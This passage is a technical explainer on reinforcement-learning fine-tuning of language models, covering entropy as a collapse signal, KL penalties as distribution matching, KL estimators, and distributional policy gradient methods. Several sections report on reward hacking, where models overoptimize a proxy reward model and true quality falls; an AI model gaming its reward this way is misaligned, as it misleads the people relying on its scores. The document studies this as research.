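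### Why falling entropy does not prove collapse

Entropy takes little compute to track during training, and many researchers read a fall in it as collapse, although it also falls when a model stops making mistakes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, presents entropy as a way to diagnose lost diversity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this use, reporting a strong correlation between lower entropy and less diverse responses.

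Let c be the probability of a correct answer. The probability of any particular correct answer is c times its share among the correct ones, and the same holds for wrong answers with 1 − c. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, and averaging gives an exact decomposition:

H(π) = h(c) + c · H(correct) + (1 − c) · H(wrong)

Here h(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and H(correct) and H(wrong) are the entropies within the correct and wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both derive this result.

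The four responses show how misleading the total can be. There is only one wrong answer, so H(wrong) is 0.

| Model | Correct | Total entropy | Right-or-wrong part h(c) | H(correct) | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Wrong answer removed | 100% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Reward maximization, time 10 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Only B left | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

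Removing A and rescaling the rest gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. Total entropy falls from 0.93 to 0.64 nats, but B is still 3.3 times as likely as C, and C nine times as likely as D. Reward maximization up to time 10 lowers total entropy to almost the same level, 0.61 nats, but cuts diversity among the correct answers by nearly half. The KL from the base model is even more misleading here, because it is lower for the partly collapsed model than for the one that has lost no correct answers.

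Total entropy can also rise while a model improves. If accuracy goes from 10% to 50%, the part of the entropy that comes from whether the answer is right or wrong grows from 0.33 to 0.69 nats.

In real models, h(c) is a tiny part of the total entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the entropy among correct answers and the entropy among wrong answers were both far above log 2, the maximum of h(c). The entropy among wrong answers was usually several times higher than that among correct ones. If the entropy is 150 nats among wrong answers and 50 among correct ones, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the total from about 110 to about 70 nats, even when neither group loses any diversity.

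Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that training could, in principle, raise accuracy this way. If an update can choose any distribution, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current one, the best update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the relative shares of B and C stay the same. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes parameters rather than choosing a distribution freely, and in the four-response model it pushed the probabilities of B and C apart. Accuracy gains therefore explain part of the fall in entropy, but they can't explain a fall in pass@k, because moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones in fixed proportions only raises pass@k.

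Training software usually logs another quantity, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the tokens of each answer. No part of it measures whether an answer is correct, but the logged value combines correct and wrong answers. Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions, using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and six training methods. Token entropy was higher in wrong answers in all 12 comparisons, and in ten of them the difference was too large to attribute to sampling noise.

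Yu and colleagues also divide the diversity among correct, validly reasoned answers into differences of strategy and differences of wording within a strategy. A model that converges on standard phrasing loses only diversity of wording. They measure diversity of strategy by the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over strategies. This number is 4 when four strategies are equally common and close to 1 when one strategy dominates.

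By this measure, every trained model with reported results lost some strategies, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number. The method that pushed token entropy almost to zero kept 84% at the smaller size and 86% at the larger. This could still be a severe loss, because the effective number can't fall below 1. If the base model had only 1.2 effective strategies per problem, keeping 84% would mean almost complete collapse. The same method also had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes, which is consistent with a severe loss, though each model had only one training run.

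All these entropies describe the answers to one prompt at a time, so they can miss a model that ignores the prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) splits the total entropy of a model's reasoning, pooled over prompts, into the average entropy within a prompt and the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If a model samples its reasoning from the same varied distribution for every prompt, the entropy within each prompt stays high while the mutual information is zero.

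## What a KL penalty changes

Standard RLHF subtracts a penalty for drift from the expected reward:

J_β(πθ) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(πθ‖π0)

The KL penalty turns reward maximization into distribution matching, because maximizing J_β amounts to matching a target distribution that the base model, the reward and β together determine.

### The target inside the objective

Both terms are averages over the trained model's own texts, so they combine into one:

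J_β(πθ) = E[r(x) − β log(πθ(x)/π0(x))]

Taking the factor −β outside gives

J_β(πθ) = −β · E[log πθ(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are −log P(x), where P(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This P is an unnormalized target. Since p = P/Z, log P(x) = log p(x) + log Z, and substituting this gives

J_β(πθ) = β log Z − β · KL(πθ‖p)

Z does not depend on θ, so the only way to raise J_β is to lower the reverse KL to p. That divergence is 0 only when πθ equals p, so p is the single best distribution. If no setting of the parameters produces p exactly, the best model is the one with the lowest reverse KL to p. This divergence is different from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from the base model.

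In the example with four responses, Z is 1.69 at β = 1, so J_β can't exceed log 1.69, or 0.53. The base model scores 0.40. A model that has collapsed completely onto the best response, D, has a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of log 100, or 4.6, so it scores −3.4, much worse than the base model.

The KL penalty gives the objective diminishing returns, which expected reward alone lacks. The marginal gain from raising the probability of a text x is r(x) − β log(πθ(x)/π0(x)) − β, which grows without limit as πθ(x) approaches 0. The optimum therefore gives some probability to every text that the base model can write.

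The penalty is older than this result. Todorov and Kappen developed KL control for general control problems, Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in 2017 as "conservative fine-tuning", and Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to train language models on human preferences. Korbak and colleagues report that Ziegler's paper mentions the optimal distribution briefly without deriving it. Their 2022 proof connects that distribution to the reverse KL. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) rederives the identity and describes it as missing from the literature on penalized reinforcement learning, so the connection was evidently still not common knowledge.

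### The base model as a prior

The target has the form of Bayes' theorem, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, and p is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues defend this interpretation, in which the reward is evidence about which texts people want and fine-tuning updates the base model on that evidence.

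Filtering the base model's responses can produce samples from p without any training. Subtracting the highest reward from all rewards leaves p unchanged, because the common factor cancels in Z. Each exp(r(x)/β) then lies between 0 and 1 and can be used as the probability of keeping x. At β = 1, one could sample responses from the base model, keep A 30% of the time, B and C 82% of the time and D always, and discard the rest. The remaining responses follow p exactly. About 51% of samples are kept at β = 1, but only 6% at β = 0.1 and 1% at β = 0.02, so this method needs more samples as the target moves away from the base model.

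Rejection sampling and penalized training are two ways of approximating the same target. For Korbak and colleagues, the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it. This also distinguishes failures caused by the target from failures to approximate it. If a model collapses because the target p is concentrated on one answer, a better optimizer will make the collapse more complete.

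The analogy is weaker for β, because the developer chooses how strong the evidence is, whereas in ordinary inference the data determine it. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings. They also don't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues (2022) observed. In the simple case where rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected reward under each target p exceeds the base model's by exactly σ√(2·KL). This would explain the observation only if real training stays close to these targets.

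The penalty adds β log π0(x) − β log πθ(x) to the reward. The first term keeps the text fluent by favoring texts that the base model finds likely, and the second favors entropy. With the second term alone, the penalty would be a plain entropy bonus, and the target would be proportional to exp(r(x)/β), as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives. In the WikiLeaks task, that target would give equal probability to every 40-token sequence containing the word, and nearly all of those are gibberish.

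### How β shapes the target

The table shows the target for the four responses, whose rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and C, and 1.2 for D.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 48% | 14% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.006% | 65% | 19% | 16% | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 0.0588 | ~0% | 43.5% | 13% | 43.5% | 1.09 | 1.85 |
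| 0.02 | ~0% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 99.8% | 1.20 | 4.59 |

A KL penalty prevents complete collapse but can still allow near-collapse. At β = 0.1 the penalty works as intended, and the wrong answer almost disappears while all three good ones remain common. At β = 0.02 every response still has a positive probability, but a sample of 100 responses would most likely contain only D.

Choosing β amounts to setting a KL budget, although Korbak and colleagues complain that β has no clear meaning. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that no model with an equal or smaller KL from the base model has a higher expected reward than the penalized optimum. In the example, β = 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 1.09 nats. The budget also depends on the rewards and the base model, so the same β implies a different budget for every prompt.

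GX-Chen and colleagues compare two texts directly. Z cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities, which leaves

log[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] = log[π0(x₁)/π0(x₂)] + [r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β

Suppose two texts are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward text is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely under the target distribution. Reward models are rarely accurate to within 0.1, so a scoring error can virtually exclude a good text from the target.

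A text with a higher reward but a lower base probability than another becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below the reward gap divided by the log of the ratio of their base probabilities. For D and B this threshold is 0.2/log 30, or 0.059. In a simulation with two good modes, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at β = 0.132 and observed it between 0.15 and 0.10. Base probabilities of long texts can differ enormously. A text that is e^20 times less likely than another under the base model needs an extra reward of 1 to become equally likely at β = 0.05, but only 0.02 at β = 0.001.

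If two texts have equal rewards, the second term is zero, and their ratio in the target is the same as in the base model at every positive β. B is 3.3 times as likely as C in every row of the table. The penalized objective therefore doesn't favor changing the relative probabilities of equally good answers, which drifted under pure reward maximization. This also means that a correct answer that was rare in the base model doesn't gain on more common answers with the same reward.

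### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a verifier, the target depends on β in a particularly simple way. Let c be the probability that the base model answers correctly. The share of wrong answers in the target is then

(1 − c) / (c · e^(1/β) + 1 − c)

as *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) derives. Suppose the verifier gives D the same reward of 1 as B and C, so that c is 0.4. The share of wrong answers is 36% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 0.2. For the WikiLeaks task, where c is about 0.0001, β = 0.2 leaves 98.5% of texts without the word, and getting it into 99% of texts would take a β of about 0.07. A penalty that hardly matters on easy prompts can thus prevent most of the improvement on hard ones.

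As β approaches 0, the probability of wrong answers goes to 0 and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, which leaves the base model filtered to correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that is always correct. At exactly β = 0, all always-correct distributions score equally, so only the course of training determines how probability is divided among the correct answers.

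A very small penalty therefore seems ideal in theory, but it has very little effect on training. The penalty for always answering B is only 0.29β larger than the penalty for the filtered distribution. At β = 0.001, the difference is 0.0003 units of reward, while random variation shifts the average reward of a batch of 512 answers by about 0.01 when the model is 92% accurate. This may be why the small penalty in Li and colleagues' simulations helped under-sampled modes so little.

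The filtered distribution also cannot serve directly as a target for the reverse KL. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, so its reverse KL to a distribution that gives wrong answers zero probability is infinite, however accurate the model is. The forward KL is finite, which is one reason methods with explicit targets use it.

### Penalizing the forward KL instead

What if the penalty were the forward KL from the base model, KL(π0‖πθ)? It becomes large when the model stops writing something the base model writes, so it might seem the better choice for preserving diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it leads to a different family of optima. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't change the objective, so r(x) + βπ0(x)/πθ(x) must have the same value Λ for every response. Solving for the model gives

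πθ(x) = βπ0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example at β = 0.1, the result is 5% for A, 15% for B, 4% for C and 76% for D. Compared with the usual penalty at the same β, this optimum has far more of the wrong answer and is also more concentrated on D. The same β doesn't mean the same strength for both penalties, but the shapes differ too. As β shrinks, wrong answers decline only in proportion to β here, whereas under the usual penalty they decline exponentially in 1/β. Equally rewarded answers keep their base-model ratio under both.

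Maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty differs from matching a target by forward KL. Matching raises the log-probability of each text x with a fixed weight p(x). With the penalty, the weight is πθ(x)r(x) + βπ0(x), which shifts as the model changes, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that in general no fixed target reproduces it. The penalty also pulls the model toward everything the base model writes, including A, whereas matching a good target would only require the model to cover good answers.

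Some widely used training code penalizes the forward KL by accident. This code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, using the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the base model to its probability under the trained model. The simplest estimator, K1, is −log ρ. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which has the same average but is never negative and is usually less noisy. The code can either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

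These choices give the same average penalty but different gradients. This is because changing the parameters also changes which texts the model samples, and differentiating the estimate alone misses this effect. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived the gradients and then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems.

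| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the loss contributes only noise, since its gradient is ∇θ log πθ, which averages to 0 over the model's samples. GRPO's version is stable but trains toward a different optimum from the p derived above. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward was more accurate than GRPO's version, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The comparison doesn't show which version keeps answers more diverse.

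*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points to a third estimator, K2, which is half the square of log ρ. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but using it as a loss term gives the correct gradient for a single token, provided the samples come from the current model. Applying it token by token to a whole text still leaves out how earlier tokens affect the divergence at later ones.

### Penalty or early stopping

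Drift from the base model generally grows during training, so a developer could limit it by stopping sooner. In one idealized case, stopping early gives exactly the same result as a KL penalty. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that its size reflects the change in the distribution, not the parameters. For a single choice among responses, each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·r(x)), where η is the step size, and renormalizes. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general form. Once the step sizes add up to t, the model's distribution is proportional to π0(x)exp(t·r(x)), which is the target for β = 1/t. Unpenalized training therefore passes through the penalized optimum for each value of β, and stopping at t = 10 produces the row for β = 0.1 in the table above.

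In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) use the same path to analyze verifier rewards. Only the total probability of correct answers changes along this path, so the remaining divergence from the target depends only on the current accuracy and the target's accuracy.

Ordinary policy gradients take a different path. In the earlier simulation without a penalty, the model had reached a KL of 0.66 nats from the base model by time 10. The optimum under a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.325 has the same KL.

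| | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at time 10 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.92 |
| Penalized optimum | 6% | 69% | 21% | 4% | 0.945 |

The penalized optimum earns more reward than the model stopped early because no model within that KL budget can earn more. It is also more diverse, since B is 3.3 times as likely as C, compared with about ten times in the model stopped early. But its advantage holds only for the reward used in training, which may poorly reflect what people want.

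Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the proxy scores. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its true score, given by the 6-billion-parameter model, first rose and then fell. Varying the penalty made no measurable difference to the true score at a given KL. The proxy score at that KL was higher with a penalty, as the theory predicts, so the gap between the two scores widened. They compared the penalty's effect to early stopping and set the penalty to 0 in all their other experiments.

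This is good evidence that a KL penalty is not a special protection against reward hacking, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The runs without an explicit penalty were also still restrained, because PPO itself limits each update. One commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argued that a well-tuned PPO can do without the explicit penalty for this reason, at least while training changes the model only a little. Gao and colleagues did not measure diversity, so none of this settles how a penalty affects it.

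Their results also give a reason not to use KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n from the model it samples from, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL for a similar improvement, so a limit that barely restricts best-of-n may severely restrict reinforcement learning.

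*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have since dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. Others keep it but periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current model. If training converges before each replacement, K rounds at strength β lead to the same target as one round at β/K, because each round applies the same reward again. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that these resets led to regions where small parameter changes affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. Penalizing the size of the gradient, which favors such regions directly, worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments on human preferences and mathematics. Their theory doesn't exclude regions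 where the reward is flat but wrong, and the gradient penalty has no term that preserves the base model's distribution.

A KL penalty can still stabilize training when a model learns from text generated by a slightly older copy of itself, as often happens in large training runs. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on arithmetic puzzles, training became unstable without a penalty. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept it stable, even with a β of only 0.005.

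## How distribution matching sets a target and trains toward it

With a KL penalty, a developer chooses a reward and β and accepts whatever target distribution follows from them. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* introduced Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). In GDC, the developer instead states requirements for the model's output as a whole and computes the distribution that meets them with the least change to the base model before training begins.

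### Requirements as averages

Each requirement in GDC consists of a feature φ, which assigns a number to every text, and a value μ that the feature must have on average. For a model that writes biographies, φ(x) could be 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Setting μ to 0.5 requires half the biographies to be about women. If φ(x) is instead 1 for texts about sports and 0 for all others, setting μ to 1 requires every text to be about sports, because a single 0 would pull the average below 1.

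Many distributions meet such requirements, and some of them are useless. A model that only ever writes two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, can meet the first one perfectly. Among all distributions c that meet the requirements, GDC therefore picks the one with the smallest KL(c‖π0). Solving this problem with one Lagrange multiplier λ_i per requirement shows that log[c(x)/π0(x)] must equal Σ λ_i φ_i(x) plus a constant, so the target is p = P/Z with

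P(x) = π0(x) · exp(Σ λ_i φ_i(x))

The feature weights λ_i are the numbers that give every feature its required average. If the base model gave all texts equal probability, p would be the highest-entropy distribution that meets the requirements, as in Jaynes's 1957 maximum entropy principle.

Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. To raise this share to 50%, exp(λ) has to be 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, so λ is about 2.53. Under the target, every biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as under the base model, and every other biography is about half as likely. Relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the target keeps the base model's fluency and variety. The target's KL divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats.

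No reward on individual biographies can make this target the only optimum. The optimum contains only women's biographies if they get a higher reward, none if they get a lower one, and any share if the rewards are equal. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reward maximization can't express such preferences. This is true of the reward alone, but adding a KL penalty makes the target expressible. With a reward of 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for any other, the penalized target π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is identical to p when β is 1/2.53, or about 0.40. Finding that β amounts to fitting λ, and a base model with a different starting share would need a different value.

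If a binary feature must average 1, no finite λ is large enough, because the share of failing texts only approaches 0 as λ grows. In the limit, the target is the base model filtered to acceptable texts:

P(x) = π0(x) · b(x)

Here b(x) is 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and Z is the probability that the base model writes an acceptable text. To stop a model from cursing, *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) correctly sets b to 1 for texts without a curse word and 0 for texts with one. The paper on Bayesian inference by Korbak and colleagues accidentally swaps the two values in the same example, so its formula, read literally, would describe a model that curses in every text.

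### How much drift a requirement demands

For any distribution c that meets the requirements, the target p satisfies the Pythagorean identity:

KL(c‖π0) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖π0)

The name comes from geometry, where squared lengths take the place of the KL divergences. If p is the point on a plane closest to π0, the line from π0 to p meets the plane at a right angle, so π0, p and any other point c on the plane form a right triangle.

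The proof starts from the difference KL(c‖π0) − KL(c‖p), which is the average of log[p(x)/π0(x)] over texts from c. By the formula for p, this average equals Σ λ_i μ_i − log Z for every c that meets the requirements. Since p itself meets them, and the difference is KL(p‖π0) when c = p, it is KL(p‖π0) for every such c. With a yes/no requirement, log[p(x)/π0(x)] is −log Z for every acceptable text, and the same argument applies.

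The identity splits a model's drift from the base model into a necessary part, KL(p‖π0), and an unnecessary part, KL(c‖p). In the example with four responses, suppose the only requirement is to avoid the wrong answer, A. The target is then the base model with A removed, and the necessary drift is 0.916 nats. A model that always answers B has drifted 1.204 nats, so 0.288 nats of its drift are unnecessary. A model that always answers D has drifted 4.605 nats, of which 3.689 are unnecessary.

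The split is exact only for models that fully meet the requirements. A model that still sometimes answers A may be closer to the base model than p is.

### Fitting the feature weights

With one binary feature and a known starting share, λ can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. With several features, finding the weights takes a numerical search because each weight affects the other features' averages. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues wanted to raise the share of biographies about science from the base model's 1.5% to 40% and art from 10.0% to 40%, while lowering business from 10.9% to 10% and sports from 19.5% to 10%. Business started almost at its goal but still needed a substantial weight, because raising science and art would otherwise have reduced its share.

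The search uses importance sampling. The developer draws a large number of texts from the base model and gives each text x a weight of exp(Σ λ_i φ_i(x)), which is the ratio P(x)/π0(x). The weighted average of a feature then estimates its average under the target. Suppose 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women. At λ = 1, each of the 74 counts 2.72 times as much as each other biography, and the estimated share about women is 18%. The estimate rises to 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 2.53. Gradient descent adjusts the λ values using the same samples throughout.

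Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search once the squared errors of the averages added up to less than 0.01. This tolerance is loose for a single requirement, since it would accept a share of 41% when the goal is 50%. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) describe an equivalent search in *disco*, a software library for these methods. The search raises λ_i while feature i is too rare under the current target and lowers it when the feature is too common.

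### The distributional policy gradient

The developer can now compute P(x) for any text but can't yet generate texts from p. Generating a text token by token would require knowing, at each step, how likely each next token is to lead to an acceptable text, which means summing over all continuations. GDC therefore trains an ordinary language model to approximate p.

The training rule is the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which comes from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. It reduces the forward KL:

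KL(p‖πθ) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log πθ(x)

Only the second sum depends on θ, so the divergence falls fastest in the direction

Σ p(x) ∇θ log πθ(x)

With samples from p, following this direction would be ordinary supervised training on those samples. Without them, we can replace p(x) by P(x)/Z and multiply and divide each term by πθ(x), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own texts:

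(1/Z) · E[ (P(x)/πθ(x)) · ∇θ log πθ(x) ]

The factor 1/Z only changes the step size, so each sampled text contributes this update:

θ ← θ + α · (P(x)/πθ(x)) · ∇θ log πθ(x)

This is REINFORCE with P(x)/πθ(x) in place of the reward. The table compares the two rules, following Korbak and colleagues.

| | Policy gradient | DPG |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a text | r(x) | P(x)/πθ(x) |
| As the text becomes more common | Weight stays the same | Weight falls |
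| Average weight, used as baseline | E[r(x)], changes during training | Z, constant |
| Weight minus baseline | r(x) − E[r(x)] | P(x)/πθ(x) − Z |
| Average effect of an update | Raises expected reward | Lowers KL(p‖πθ) |

For a yes/no requirement, the first DPG update matches a REINFORCE update with b as the reward, because πθ starts equal to π0 and so P(x)/πθ(x) equals b(x). The two rules differ once the model has changed. Suppose training has already pushed the four-response model most of the way to B, and the reward is 1 for each of the three correct answers.

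| Response | Model | Target | P/πθ | P/πθ − Z | r − E[r] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0% | 0 | −0.40 | −0.92 |
| B | 83% | 75% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| C | 8% | 22.5% | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| D | 1% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The policy gradient still pushes B up. If every response has its own logit, B's logit rises about ten times as fast as C's, because the model samples B ten times as often. DPG pushes B down and C and D up. Its average push on a response's logit is Z · [p(x) − πθ(x)], which is positive when the response is rarer than the target requires and negative when it is too common. Pure reward maximization has no such correction, because a correct answer gets the same reward however often the model gives it.

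A KL penalty also supplies a restoring force, because a text's penalized reward falls as its probability rises, but this force is much weaker than DPG's. If the probability of a text triples, its DPG weight drops to a third, while its penalized reward at β = 0.1 drops by only 0.11.

### Why the weight is not a reward

Since DPG looks like REINFORCE with a different reward, one might think that it maximizes the average of P(x)/πθ(x). But that average can't change:

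E[P(x)/πθ(x)] = Σ πθ(x) · P(x)/πθ(x) = Σ P(x) = Z

The resemblance is misleading because the weight depends on θ. When a reward depends on the parameters, the gradient of its average has two parts. The first is the policy-gradient term, the average of the reward times ∇θ log πθ(x). The second is the average gradient of the reward itself. For P(x)/πθ(x), the two parts cancel because the average reward is constant in θ. DPG uses only the first part, which reduces the forward KL.

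The penalized reward in RLHF also depends on θ, but the second part of the gradient is −β times the average of ∇θ log πθ(x), which is 0. Standard RLHF therefore maximizes the average of its penalized reward, which is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to a target. DPG has no such equivalence between maximizing an average reward and minimizing a divergence.

### The baseline

Without a baseline, DPG never directly lowers a sampled text's probability, because P(x)/πθ(x) is never negative. Overproduced texts lose probability only because other texts gain more, and this correction is reliable only on average over many samples. For example, a small batch sampled from the model in the table above might contain only B. Each copy has a weight of 0.36, so the update would make B even more common.

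Korbak and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average weight, Z, from each weight. As with any constant baseline, this leaves the average update unchanged. The same batch of B's now has weights of −0.04, so the update lowers B's probability. The benefit is greatest near the end of training. When the model matches the target, P(x)/πθ(x) equals Z for every text that p can produce, so subtracting Z makes each sample's update 0. Without the baseline, every sample would still change the parameters with a weight of Z, and these changes would cancel only on average, so the model would keep fluctuating around the optimum.

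Z is also easier to estimate than the baseline in ordinary policy gradients. It stays the same throughout training, so estimates from all batches can go into one running average. Estimating Z from only the current batch would undo part of the benefit. If a batch contained only B's, the estimate would be 0.36, the same as the weight of each sample, so the update would be 0. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this cancellation in a version of DPG that normalizes the weights within each batch.

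The constant that minimizes the variance is an average of the weights in which texts with larger gradients count more. It equals Z only if the size of a text's gradient is unrelated to its weight, so Z is generally not quite the best constant to subtract. Korbak and colleagues still measured lower gradient variance with Z than without a baseline, both for a single required word and for a required gender balance.

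### Sampling from a separate proposal

Parshakova and colleagues first sampled from the model in training, as in the formulas above, and had trouble getting it to converge. They put this down partly to the constant change in the distribution they were sampling from. Their solution was to sample from a separate proposal q that stays fixed for a while. The weight becomes P(x)/q(x), and the baseline becomes Z · πθ(x)/q(x), which corrects for the different source of the samples. The full algorithm, KL-adaptive DPG with a baseline, works as follows:

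1. Start with both πθ and q equal to the base model.
2. Sample a batch of texts from q.
3. For each text, change θ by α · [P(x)/q(x) − Z · πθ(x)/q(x)] · ∇θ log πθ(x).
4. Add the batch average of P(x)/q(x) to the running estimate of Z.
5. Estimate KL(p‖πθ) and KL(p‖q) from the same texts. If the model is closer to the target than the proposal is, replace q with a copy of the model.
6. Return to step 2.

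If q were equal to p, every text would have the same weight P(x)/q(x) = Z, and without the baseline the procedure would be supervised training on unlimited fresh examples from p. Parshakova and colleagues tested how close the real algorithm comes to that ideal. They used random strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a certain pattern, because this target is simple enough to sample from directly. On average, models trained with DPG came within 2% of the test cross-entropy of models trained on direct samples.

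Replacing the proposal matters most for rare requirements. If a word occurs in one base-model text in 10,000 and q never changes, 9,999 of every 10,000 samples have a weight of 0 throughout training. Once 1% of the trained model's texts contain the word, switching q to that model makes useful samples 100 times as common. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals for words that GPT-2 uses in roughly one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The adaptive versions converged faster, and their advantage was larger for rarer words.

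### A separate target for each prompt

The algorithm so far produces one distribution over texts, but translation and question answering require a different distribution for each prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extends DPG to this case. Each prompt c has its own target, P_c(x) = π0(x|c) · b(x, c), and its own normalizing constant Z_c, the probability that the base model gives an acceptable answer to c. Training minimizes the forward KL averaged over prompts, so that one model approximates all the targets.

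The update now weights each answer by P_c(x) / (Z_c · πθ(x|c)). With a single target, 1/Z could be folded into the step size, but Z_c differs between prompts. Suppose the base model answers one prompt acceptably half of the time and another only 0.5% of the time. Leaving out Z_c would make the first prompt count 100 times as much as the second. If the model could match every target exactly, the optimum would still be the same, but a real model would match the targets for hard prompts less closely.

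The conditional algorithm samples M answers to each prompt and estimates Z_c as the average of P_c(x)/πθ(x|c) over them. The weights therefore add up to about M whenever at least one answer is acceptable, so a lone acceptable answer gets a weight of about M, however rare or common such answers are. If no answer is acceptable, the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round. This happens often with hard requirements. One task required the model to write numbers such as "two" as digits when translating into French, which the base model did in only 0.6% of cases. At that rate, 100 samples contain no acceptable translation 55% of the time.

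*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids estimating Z_c by defining the target only over the group of answers the model has just sampled for a prompt, so normalizing requires a sum over just a few answers. With the forward KL, the method changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to the difference between its target share and its current share within the group, much like the restoring force above. The limitation is that the target is undefined for answers outside the group.

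### Rare texts and noisy weights

Adaptive proposals don't help until the first acceptable texts appear. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) speed up this phase by prompting the base model to satisfy the requirement and using the prompted model as the first proposal. Dividing by q(x) corrects for the prompt's influence, so the target stays the same. The correction works well only if the prompted model produces the full range of acceptable texts, and Kim and colleagues found that prompting alone tended to produce less diverse texts than the target.

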